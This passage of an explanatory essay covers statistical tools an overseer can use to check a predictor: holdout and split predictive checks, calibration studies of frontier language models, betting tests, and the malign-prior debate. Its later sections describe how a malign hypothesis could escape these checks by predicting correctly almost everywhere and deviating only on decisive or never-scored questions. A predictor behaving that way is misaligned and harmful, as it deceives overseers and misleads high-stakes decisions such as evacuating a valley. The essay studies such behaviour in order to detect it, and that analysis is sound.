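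Counting the switches between heads and tails gives a very different result. The real sequence has only one switch. With a fair coin, each of the 19 tosses after the first has an even chance of differing from the one before it, so there are 2^19 equally likely patterns of switches. One of them has no switches and 19 have one. The probability of at most one switch is therefore 20/2^19, or about 0.00004.

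The model still fails if the coin's bias is unknown. If the predictor begins by treating every bias as equally likely, step 1 sometimes draws a coin that favors one side, which makes long runs more common. The probability of at most one switch rises, but only to about 0.0005. Every hypothesis in this model treats the tosses as independent, so none of them explains the pattern.

An overseer should choose the statistic before looking at the data, or confirm the result on new data, because almost any sequence has some feature that looks odd in hindsight.

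The flood example in the section on wrong models also shows why the choice of statistic matters. Model A, which had the better log loss, put the daily chance of an extreme flood at 1 in a million when the true chance was 1 in 10,000. It would also pass a check on the average water level. But a check on the number of extreme floods in 10,000 days would probably expose the error, because Model A gives only a 1% chance of seeing any, while the true chance is 63%.

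### Using the same data twice

The posterior predictive check compares a model with the same data used to fit it, and more data does not remove this weakness. Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. The fitted bias is close to 70%, so about half of the simulated datasets have more than 700 heads and half have fewer. Because the model was fitted to match the number of heads, a check on that number gives a p-value near 0.5, and would do so even if all the heads had come first.

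Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, prove this for a more serious error. Their model assumes that the data follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. The data actually come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values keep the average from settling no matter how many observations there are. With the average as the statistic, the p-value approaches 0.5 as the data grow, just as it does when the model is correct. They chose the average because it makes the failure easy to prove, and note that the largest value would have exposed the error.

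The problem also affects how people should read the p-values. Ideally, a correct model would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a 5% threshold rejected it 5% of the time. Posterior predictive p-values often bunch around 0.5 instead, so a value of 0.4 might be surprising even though it looks ordinary.

Statisticians have proposed rescaling the p-values so that they spread out evenly under a correct model. In the bell-curve example, Moran and colleagues show that two such methods produce evenly spread p-values for both kinds of data. The rescaled test has the right rate of false alarms but still can't detect the error.

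### Holding some data back

The repair that Moran and colleagues propose is to split the data. The overseer fits the model to one part, simulates new datasets from it, and compares these with the part that the model has not seen:

p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new )

The model was fitted only to y_obs, so it can't have fitted the noise in y_new. Moran and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard technical conditions, a correct model gives evenly spread p-values for any statistic that approximately follows a bell curve. In the Cauchy example, the chance of rejecting the wrong model approaches 100%.

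They also tested a regression with 50 observations and 100 inputs, enough inputs for the model to easily fit random noise. A prior that keeps the inputs' effects small prevents this, and both checks accepted the model with such a prior. As they loosened the prior, the model's estimates got worse and the holdout p-values fell toward zero, but the ordinary p-values stayed near 0.5. The checks also differed on a model of the topics in *New York Times* articles, where only the holdout check showed that the model had fitted noise.

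Splitting the data leaves less data for both fitting and checking the model. The p-value also depends on which observations fall into which part.

In *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, Li and Huggins (2022) independently proposed the same check and found a limit on its power. One of their experiments used a Poisson model, a standard model for counts in which the variance equals the average. The real counts had the same average as the model but 201 times the variance. When the statistic was the average, the ordinary check almost never rejected the model. The split check rejected it about 90% of the time, and more data did not raise that rate.

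More data makes the average of the held-out counts more precise, but it narrows the model's predicted range for that average at the same rate. The gap between the observed and predicted averages therefore stays about the same relative to the width of that range. If the counts vary less than the model assumes, the split check will almost never reject the model, because the observed average will fall well within the range.

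Li and Huggins's solution is a divided check:

1. Divide the data into many groups.
2. Run a separate split check on each group.
3. Test whether the resulting p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

With 5,000 observations, the recommended setting gives 64 groups of about 78. Counts that vary more than the model assumes push the p-values toward 0 and 1, and counts that vary less push them toward the middle, so the final test can detect both errors. In the count experiments, its detection rate reached 100% except when the true variance was 90% of the assumed one. However, the divided check needs a large dataset, and a better statistic can make it unnecessary. With the average of the squared counts as the statistic, the ordinary check found the excess variation almost every time.

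### When holding data back is impractical

Some data are hard to split into one part for fitting a model and another for testing it. Seismic tomography, for example, is an inverse problem, meaning that scientists infer hidden causes from their effects. They estimate how fast waves travel through different parts of the ground from the times at which the waves reach sensors. The measurements depend on much of the same rock, so held-out measurements are not independent of the rest. Repeated fitting also takes a lot of computation because each simulation requires solving a physical equation.

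Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, fit the model to all the data in two ways and compare the results. Both methods choose a set of weights Q for the hypotheses, and both penalize weights that stray from the prior. They differ in how they score the fit:

- Ordinary Bayesian weights minimize −Σᵢ Σ_h Q(h) log P_h(yᵢ) + D(Q‖prior).
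- Predictively oriented weights minimize −Σᵢ log [ Σ_h Q(h) P_h(yᵢ) ] + D(Q‖prior).

P_h(yᵢ) is the probability that hypothesis h gives to observation i, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence defined earlier. The first formula averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses, while the second uses the log loss of their combined prediction.

In the earlier example, the coin is fair but the model allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. After 210 heads in 400 flips, ordinary Bayesian weights overwhelmingly favor the 80% coin. The predictively oriented weights are about 54% for the 80% coin and 46% for the 20% coin, which gives a 52.5% chance of heads. If the true chance of heads had been 80%, both methods would have settled on the 80% coin. A large difference between their predictions is therefore a sign that no single hypothesis fits.

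To decide how large a difference is suspicious, Liu and colleagues:

1. Measure the difference between the two sets of predictions on the real data.
2. Simulate many datasets from the fitted model, as if it were correct.
3. Fit both sets of weights to each simulated dataset and measure the difference again.
4. Reject the model if the real difference is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

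They prove that this test has the right rate of false alarms in large samples for certain regression models, given a condition on how quickly the difference shrinks. It is not yet known whether that condition holds. In simulations, the test could detect a wrong model. The full procedure required too much computation for the seismic problem, but a visual comparison of the two sets of weights distinguished a correct model from ones that had the sensors in the wrong places.

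Unlike a predictive check, this method immediately gives the user a replacement, the predictively oriented forecast. But a better forecast of coin flips does not show that the coin is fair.

### Generative models with a wrong assumption

A model can also produce realistic data while one of its assumptions is false. Many generative models represent each item, such as an image, by a short hidden code, which a decoder turns back into data. The designer usually assumes that the codes follow a bell curve. The codes of real items often form clusters instead, so decoding random points from the bell curve gives poor results. Many systems therefore learn the actual distribution of codes after training and draw new codes from it.

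Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, published a check for such systems in September 2026. It divides the data into three parts:

1. Fit the model to the first part.
2. Convert the second part into codes, and use them to estimate the distribution of codes.
3. Draw new codes from that distribution and decode them into simulated data.
4. Compare a statistic of the simulated data with its value in the third part.

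Their main result is about probabilistic principal component analysis, a classic method that summarizes many measurements with a few hidden factors. They prove that if the statistic is the average of the measurements, the check gives evenly spread p-values even when the assumed distribution of the factors is wrong. The result requires a large number of measurements, factors that affect many of them so that the model can recover the factors accurately, and a third part of the data that is much smaller than the other two.

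In 500 simulated datasets, the true factors formed two clusters, but the model assumed a single bell curve. Data simulated from the bell curve almost always failed the check, while data based on the learned codes passed about as often as data from a correct model would.

The results were mixed for variational autoencoders, which use neural networks to produce and decode the codes. The p-values were consistent with an even spread for daily stock-index returns and images of handwritten digits when the researchers reused codes from real items. However, too many p-values were near 0 and 1 for artificial data with many extreme values. Dutta and Moran acknowledge that users must verify the conditions separately for each kind of model.

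Passing this check means that the whole system generates data like the real data, as measured by one statistic. It does not show that the model's assumptions are true, because the check is designed to pass some models with a false assumption.

### Letting a language model extend its own data

Step 1 of the posterior predictive check requires drawing a hypothesis, but a language model provides no list of hypotheses to draw from. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) replaces the hypothesis with data that the model generates. An ideal predictor could identify a hypothesis almost exactly after seeing many examples produced by it, so a long enough dataset can stand in for the hypothesis.

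Suppose the overseer has movie reviews labeled positive or negative, and wants to know whether a language model can learn the task from examples. The procedure is:

1. Put n labeled reviews in the prompt and hold back the rest as test data.
2. Have the model write another labeled review, add it to the prompt, and repeat until there are N reviews. This extended dataset represents one hypothesis.
3. Using the extended dataset as the prompt, have the model write n more labeled reviews, each independently of the others. These are the simulated data.
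4. Calculate the average log loss per token (a word or part of a word) for the simulated reviews and for the real test reviews, using the extended dataset as the prompt for both.
5. Return to the original n reviews and repeat steps 2 to 4, M times in all. Each extension can lead to a different hypothesis.

The generative predictive p-value is the share of repetitions in which the simulated reviews have at least as high a loss as the real ones:

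p = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ loss(simulatedⱼ | extendedⱼ) ≥ loss(test | extendedⱼ) ]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. A low p-value means that the model assigns lower probability to the real reviews than to the reviews it generates, which suggests that it has not learned the task.

Jesson and colleagues prove that if the extension were infinitely long, this p-value would equal the one from a posterior predictive check with held-out data. The theorem requires the following:

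- The model behaves as if it were averaging over hypotheses under which the examples are independent.
- Different hypotheses give different probabilities to the data, so that enough data can tell them apart.
- The average size of the log-likelihood under the prior is finite for every dataset.
- The spaces of hypotheses and observations meet technical conditions that ordinary numbers and text satisfy.

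In practice, a dataset can only be extended by a finite amount, and the researchers leave the size of the resulting error to future work. Falck and colleagues found that language models' predictions often drift as the models' own output is added to their input, so the first condition is also doubtful for these models. An extended dataset may then reflect that drift rather than any hypothesis the model started with.

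The experiments test whether the p-value is useful anyway. In each experiment, the researchers predicted that a model would fail at a task whenever the p-value was below a threshold, and they tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.5.

| Data | Tasks the model could do | Tasks it could not | Examples in the prompt (n) | Examples added (N − n) | Repetitions (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number pairs | Curves like those in training | A different kind of curve | 2 to 200 | 200 | 40 |
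| Text | Movie-review sentiment, news topics | Matching medical questions, judging whether one sentence implies another | 4 to 64 | 10 | 20 |
| Small images | House numbers | Handwritten digits, photographs | 2 to 8 | 8 | 100 |

For text, the team used Llama-2 7B, whose error rate on the two hard tasks was only slightly better than random guessing. The p-value distinguished the hard tasks from the easy ones with better than 50% accuracy at every threshold. For images, the accuracy was always above two thirds, the score for predicting failure every time. A threshold of 0.05 generally worked best. The researchers also tried a version that needs less computation because it skips the extension in step 2. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the tasks that the model could not do.

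This is encouraging evidence that the method works without access to a model's internals. But the text experiments covered only four tasks and models that are now old, and the failures were large. An overseer worried about a simulation hypothesis would be using a model that handles ordinary dam records very well, so the p-value would probably be high.

### Testing programs that language models write

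When a language model writes its statistical model as a program, an overseer can fit the program, simulate data from it and apply the usual checks. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, studied how well this works. They built 200 test cases with 14 kinds of statistical error, such as using a bell curve for data with extreme outliers, and every faulty program ran without crashing.

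| Check | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% |
| Predictive checks, simulation-based calibration and tests of the fitting algorithm | 62% |
| The same, plus a comparison with a small library of standard models | 78% |
| Predictive checks, tests of the fitting algorithm and a comparison with the correct program | 88% |

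The combined checks in the last three rows wrongly flagged about 2% of correct programs. The last row is an upper limit, because an overseer who had the correct program wouldn't need the check. Simulation-based calibration did poorly because it doesn't use the real data.

The detection rate depended heavily on the type of error. Even with the correct program for comparison, the checks found only 26% of the cases in which a program used the wrong formula to connect its inputs to its predictions. These programs often still matched the features of the data that the researchers measured.

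The team also asked nine language models to write programs from plain descriptions of a task. Of the programs that ran, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o mini) used the wrong statistical model, and ordinary software tests flagged none of those faulty programs.

Telling the models what the checks had found helped them fix their errors. For 98 faulty programs by the seven more capable models, this feedback led to a successful repair 84% of the time, compared with 71% for a review by another language model and 46% for a general request to improve the program. When the researchers reported only that all the software tests had passed, the success rate was 36%, apparently because the models left faulty programs unchanged once told of the passed tests.

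These are mostly small, classical models, and the researchers knew the right answer for each. But more than half of the errors were detectable without knowing the correct program, so an overseer has good reason to ask for a written model where possible.

### Hypotheses that predict the same data

All of these checks compare real data with the hypotheses' predictions. The ordinary hypothesis and the simulation story make the same predictions about the dam's past record, so it doesn't matter which one step 1 draws. The simulation story's weight therefore doesn't affect the p-value, whichever statistic the overseer uses and however they split the record.

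The other methods have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues' two sets of weights would produce identical predictions of the past record, leaving no difference to detect. In Jesson and colleagues' procedure, adding more data from the same period to the record would not favor either hypothesis. Xu and colleagues likewise note that no predictive check can distinguish programs that give identical predictions but describe different causes.

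Even data on which the hypotheses disagree may not produce a low p-value. For example, the dam's alarm sounds in 10% of weeks under the ordinary hypothesis and 50% under the exotic one. Suppose the overseer holds back 50 weeks of data and finds five alarms. The chance of five or fewer is 62% under the ordinary hypothesis and about two in a billion under the exotic one. The predictor's mixture gives the ordinary hypothesis a weight of 0.4, so the p-value under the mixture is 0.4 × 62%, or about 25%, which is not unusually low.

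The check passes because the ordinary hypothesis explains the data, even though it has the smaller weight. In general, the mixture's p-value is at least as large as each hypothesis's weight multiplied by its p-value. A predictive check on the mixture therefore fails only if the hypotheses that fit the data have very little weight.

Updating the predictor on the same 50 weeks would be far more informative. The weight of the exotic hypothesis would fall from 0.6 to about one in 65 million, and the reported chance of failure would fall from 54.8% to 2%. So after running a check, an overseer should also give the held-out data to the predictor and see how its answer changes. If the predictor can write out its hypotheses, the overseer can check each one separately.

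### Choosing which data to hold back

A random sample of past days is a poor way to expose an exotic hypothesis, because it resembles the data the hypothesis already fits. The overseer needs data from situations in which the hypotheses might disagree.

For data collected over time, Li and Huggins distinguish between holding back scattered stretches and everything after a certain date. They suggest the second for models that will make medium- or long-term predictions. An overseer could fit a dam model to records up to 2010 and compare its simulations with what happened later. If the model includes a simulation story in which the copying stops when the supplied record ends, the records after 2010 would be evidence against that story.

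Li and Huggins also consider data that fall into groups, such as records from many dams. Holding back some years from every dam tests whether the model describes each dam well, while holding back entire dams tests whether its assumptions hold for new dams. To judge a forecast of failure, the overseer should include dams that failed or nearly failed, and choose a statistic related to failure, such as the highest pressure behind the wall.

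The held-out data must also be new to the predictor. A language model may have been trained on public dam records, and leaving them out of the prompt would not make them new to it. The check would then use the same data twice and could be as lenient as the ordinary version. Records that were created after training ended or never made public are safer.

Sometimes the most useful data do not exist yet. For example, ground sensors near the quarry could reveal that a model leaves out blasting, but only after the blasting begins.

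None of these choices helps against a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the engineer's model about everything except the question being asked. If the two differ only on whether the dam fails this year, no observation could count against the exotic hypothesis until the year ends with the dam still standing.

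## Scoring probabilities against known outcomes

When the year ends, the overseer learns whether the dam failed. That one outcome is weak evidence about the accuracy of a 54.8% forecast, which gives both results similar probabilities. But with a long record of forecasts and outcomes, the overseer can measure how far the predictor's probabilities are from what happened, without knowing how the predictor produced them.

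### Computing the calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE), introduced in the first section, is the average size of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For yes-or-no forecasts sorted into bins by stated probability, the formula is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total number, p̄_b is the bin's average stated probability, and ȳ_b is the share of its events that happened.

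In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, and the model then tried to solve the remaining 87.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
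|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 0.900 | 0.010 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.513. The model expected to solve about 54 problems and solved nine.

Its probabilities still contained some information. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses a standard formula that separates this kind of information from calibration:

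Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between bins. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. For the conjectures, the formula gives roughly 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. A forecaster that assigned every problem a probability of 10.3%, the overall success rate, would have scored 0.093, so nearly all of the excess came from poor calibration.

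The researchers built the list in a way that probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. The model selected problems it predicted it could solve, which favors problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

ECE also depends on the number of forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated predictor made 300 forecasts, spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.06. With 100 forecasts, it would be about 0.10. Checking forecasts of rare events takes even more data. Among 100 dams with a stated 2% chance of failure, a calibrated predictor would see four or more failures about 14% of the time, so four failures would be weak evidence that the true rate was 4% rather than 2%.

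### How well calibrated frontier models are

Developers publish little about how well their models' probabilities match known outcomes. According to a survey in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 report was the last on a major frontier model to include calibration curves. The later reports it lists, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, contain no calibration measurements, so the evidence comes mostly from outside researchers.

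Several studies found serious overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on 300 questions from a prediction market and found expected calibration errors between 0.12 and 0.40. Only one model had a better Brier score than a forecaster using the base rate. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date and found substantial overconfidence. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "no".

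Newer models can differ greatly in calibration on the same task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98% but were right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on ordinary questions and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

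*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found smaller calibration errors on 15 text-labeling tasks, with median ECEs of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5.

Models can be underconfident too. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes questions whose answers a model cannot know. Strong models tended to state 25%, the lowest confidence allowed, even though they guessed right much more often than that.

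It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. The prediction-market study found that it made calibration worse, while *ConfidenceBench* found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard amount. Both results may hold, because a model can become more accurate while its calibration gets worse.

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human ones. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with people who have exceptional forecasting records, though it has to extrapolate from human forecasts collected in 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Large calibration errors would make such accuracy hard to reach,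 so these systems are probably fairly well calibrated on those questions.

Calibration therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model. A model's low ECE on labeling text would be a poor reason to trust its forecast about a dam. The ECE may also fail to reveal an exotic hypothesis. If the hypothesis added 50 percentage points to one answer in every 1,000, it could raise the ECE by at most 0.0005.

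### Betting against the reports

An overseer who recomputed the calibration error after every outcome, and stopped at the first alarming result, would raise too many false alarms. A betting test allows the overseer to check after every outcome and stop at any time. The overseer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, α. For each question, the overseer then:

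1. Reads the predictor's probability p.
2. Chooses a different probability q before the outcome is known.
3. Multiplies the wealth by q/p if the event happens, or by (1−q)/(1−p) if it does not.
4. Rejects the predictor's reports if the wealth has reached 1/α.

If the reports are right, the expected multiplier is

p × q/p + (1−p) × (1−q)/(1−p) = q + (1−q) = 1

The overseer therefore expects neither to gain nor to lose, whatever the choice of q, and the wealth has the martingale property. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, then limits the chance of a false alarm:

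P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the overseer stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Stopping cannot raise the expected wealth above 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, that outcome alone would contribute more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the expected wealth, which is impossible.

The conjecture forecasts would fail this test quickly. If the overseer had bet that each problem was half as likely to be solved as the model stated, every solved problem would have halved the wealth, and every unsolved problem in the lowest bin would have multiplied it by about 1.55. Calculated from the average probability in each bin, the final wealth would be about 10^18. At the average rate of growth, the wealth would pass 20 after about seven problems.

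The 5% limit does not strictly apply here, because it holds only if each report takes account of all earlier outcomes. The model gave all its probabilities before it started, and some problems had closely related proofs. Even so, dependence between a few problems could hardly explain a result this extreme.

The dam predictor is much harder to catch. It gives the alarm a 34% chance of sounding in the first week, while the true chance is 10% if the dam is real. An overseer who bets at 10% would multiply their wealth by 0.90/0.66, or 1.36, after a quiet week. After five quiet weeks, their wealth would be about 2.3 times its starting value, but it could never exceed 2.5 times, however much data they collected.

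### How much a mixture can lose

The limit of 2.5 comes from the same mathematics as the log-loss guarantee in the first section. Suppose one of the hypotheses in the mixture is true and starts with weight w. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence of observations D includes that hypothesis's contribution, so

P_mix(D) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(D) ≥ w P_true(D)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

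−ln P_mix(D) ≤ −ln P_true(D) + ln(1/w)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities given to each observation in turn, so the total log loss is minus the logarithm of that product. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w), no matter how long the sequence is.

Someone who bets against the predictor using the true hypothesis's probabilities ends up with wealth P_true(D)/P_mix(D), which is at most 1/w. With a weight of 0.4, the limit is 2.5, so an overseer who rejects the predictor at a wealth of 20 would never reject it by betting this way. If the ordinary hypothesis is true, any other betting strategy would have at most a one in eight chance of ever reaching 20.

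In the dam example, ln(1/0.4) is 0.916 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Suppose the exotic hypothesis predicts failure with a probability of 90% every year, and the dam keeps standing:

| Year | Reported chance of failure | Extra loss compared with the engineer | Exotic weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 0.774 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.127 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.014 | 0.002 |

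After three years, the predictor has incurred almost all of the 0.916 loss, and its reports are close to the engineer's. But most of that loss comes in the first year, when the overseer has to decide whether to evacuate the valley.

Rathmanner and Hutter prove a similar bound for when the true hypothesis always predicts the next observation with certainty. The probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong observations then add up to at most ln(1/w), even over an infinite sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter note that such bounds do not limit the error of any particular prediction.

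They also note that after n identical observations, Solomonoff induction gives an exception a probability roughly proportional to 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. An exception is therefore more probable after exactly a million observations than after most other seven-digit numbers, because a shorter program can output a million. The total bound still holds, but the probability of an exception is concentrated at values of n that short programs can output.

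### Whether enough data removes malign hypotheses

People who disagree about the malign-prior argument, described earlier, also disagree about what this bound implies. A review posted with Xu's essay argues that enough data solves the problem. In any computable world, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as the best program, so agents who keep distorting its predictions must lose influence. The reviewer admits that nobody knows how much data this would take, because the bound contains a constant that no program can compute.

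The reviewer also notes that the guarantee applies only to computable worlds, and a world that responds to the output of an uncomputable predictor is not computable. Such feedback is common. For example, if investors trust a forecast that a bank will collapse, they may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. The reviewer concludes that malign hypotheses are a danger mainly where Solomonoff induction already fails for other reasons.

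A commenter on the review objects that some important decisions never produce feedback, so agents who can recognize those decisions could keep their weight by predicting correctly everywhere else. The reviewer responds that the overseer needs a way to identify the right answer for every class of question the agents could recognize, so that the training data can include examples. The commenter agrees but adds that the overseer must also find the relevant questions in advance. Otherwise, the first one to arise could cause a catastrophe before anyone learned from it.

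Commenters had much the same argument under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One cited the bound on total error in response to the worry that a computable version of Solomonoff induction might find a program with its own goals. Another replied that such a program could keep its total error far below the bound and choose when to make its few false predictions, or make them about options that nobody is likely to choose. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bound could rule out such programs.

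The dam example shows how a false prediction can prevent its own test. Suppose the overseer reads the 54.8% and drains the reservoir. The dam can no longer fail, so nobody learns whether it would have failed with the water in place. The predictor incurs no log loss and the exotic hypothesis keeps its weight of 0.6, so the same thing could happen the next year at another dam.

The objectors do not dispute the bound, which is a theorem. But it covers only predictions that the overseer can compare with outcomes, and it limits the total loss on those predictions without limiting when the loss occurs. It therefore implies that data will weaken a hypothesis that keeps making visible mistakes, but not that data will remove one whose only mistake is on the next decisive question or on questions whose answers nobody ever sees. The objectors have the stronger argument about one-off decisions like the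 dam, although the commenter who raised the objection under Xu's essay also thinks malign priors are unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

### How many questions to test

If an exotic hypothesis changes the answers to only a few questions, the overseer has to find at least one of them. Suppose it affects a fraction f of the questions and the overseer picks n at random. The chance that the sample includes an affected question is

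1 − (1 − f)^n

If a small fraction f of questions is affected, the overseer needs about 3/f randomly chosen questions for a 95% chance of including at least one affected question. For f = 1/1,000, that is n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000 questions. If one question in a million is affected, the overseer needs about three million.

Samples of 3,000 questions are feasible for some subjects. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* drew that many from more than 600,000 settled questions on the prediction market Polymarket. A sample of 300, the size used in the earlier prediction-market study, would have only a 26% chance of including at least one affected question.

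It is easier to include an affected question among those scored than to recognize it from its outcome. If the predictor gave a dam a 54.8% chance of failing and the dam stood, the overseer would have no particular reason for suspicion, because dams given that probability by a calibrated predictor would stand about 45% of the time.

A betting test needs several such cases. Each time a dam stands after a report of 54.8%, a bet at the engineer's 2% multiplies the wealth by 2.17, so four such outcomes would bring it to 22. The overseer would need about 7,800 random questions for a 95% chance of finding at least four affected ones. This assumes that the overseer bets only on the affected questions, and so already has a good independent estimate for them. It also assumes that the predictor does not learn from the outcomes, as when a language model answers each question in a separate session. If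 the predictor updated its weights, the limit of 2.5 would protect it.

Random sampling also relies on affected questions being as likely as any others to have known outcomes. A malign hypothesis might deviate only when somebody is about to make an important decision, while most questions with known outcomes are about routine matters. The overseer can improve the chance of catching such deviations by sampling heavily from important decisions and rare failures, but cannot include questions that will never have an outcome.

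As with held-out data, the predictor must not already know the answers. Khaitan and colleagues removed six conjectures that other mathematicians had solved before the model made its forecasts. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) avoided the problem by testing four models on the tournament's 104 matches, all played after the models' training had ended. Waiting for new outcomes gives an overseer cleaner data, but it may take years to observe enough dam failures.

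### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the events. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) prove that some forecasting method has a calibration error that approaches zero on every possible sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the outcomes.

The forecaster has to choose its forecasts partly at random. If the opponent could work out the next forecast, it could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise. The forecasts would then never match how often the event happened. With a random forecast, the opponent must choose the outcome before the forecaster draws the number.

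Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a simple method. The forecaster uses only a fixed set of probabilities, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a record for each:

1. If the events given one of these probabilities have happened exactly as often as stated so far, or if the forecaster has not used it yet, the forecaster states that probability.
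2. Otherwise, it finds two neighboring values, such as 30% and 35%, where events given the lower one have happened too often and events given the higher one have happened too rarely. Such a pair must exist, because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and a forecast of 100% can never be too low.
3. It chooses between the two at random, favoring the one with the smaller accumulated error.

If the event happens, a forecast of 30% makes the forecaster's record worse and a forecast of 35% makes it better. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds in step 3, they nearly cancel on average, whatever the outcome. The method uses no information about the events except earlier outcomes.

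Reaching a low calibration error can take many forecasts. Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts: The Minimax Proof* shows that N³ forecasts are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so 8,000 are enough for an expected error of at most 5%.

If the overseer also required a low Brier score to catch such a forecaster, any fixed standard strict enough to exclude ignorant forecasters would also exclude an expert on events that are hard to predict. On a series of fair coin flips, for example, even someone who knows the true probabilities scores 0.25.

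*The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends the problem to a very broad class of tests. Suppose a test compares a finite series of forecasts with the outcomes, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities always has at least a 95% chance of passing. Then a forecaster who knows nothing can also have about a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes are.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to announce the true probabilities, the forecaster could report them and pass 95% of the time. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, implies that a forecaster who can randomize its forecasts can pass about as often without the announcement. The result also applies to the betting test over a fixed number of questions, as long as the overseer chooses the betting strategy in advance.

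These results are less worrying in practice than they sound. Foster's method requires each outcome before the next forecast, while a language model answering in separate sessions usually receives no outcomes. Passing a test may also be computationally difficult. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster can reliably pass only by solving very hard computational problems.

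The overseer can also ask for more than one forecast at a time. *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2006) studies forecasters who must state in advance the probability of every possible sequence of outcomes. It shows that some tests then pass a forecaster who knows the true theory, while an ignorant one cannot count on passing. For an AI, this would mean asking what probabilities it would give after many different histories, including ones that never occur.

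A comparison between forecasters is more practical. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, the overseer can reliably identify that forecaster by checking which one gave the outcomes more probability. The test works within a fixed number of forecasts, unless the two give nearly the same probabilities almost all the time. An overseer could compare the predictor with a dam engineer this way, but would need a record of cases where they disagreed.

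## Asking about the hypotheses behind an answer

An overseer who suspects that a forecast rests on a strange hypothesis can ask the predictor about it. In the dam example, four questions are enough to take the report apart:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the dam fail this year? | 54.8% |
| Will it fail, assuming that the records describe a real dam? | 2% |
| Will it fail, assuming that they do not? | 90% |
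| Do the records describe a real dam? | 40% |

The last three answers explain the first, which is the weighted average of 2% and 90%. The earlier checks used only the blended number, so they could give at most a hint of this.

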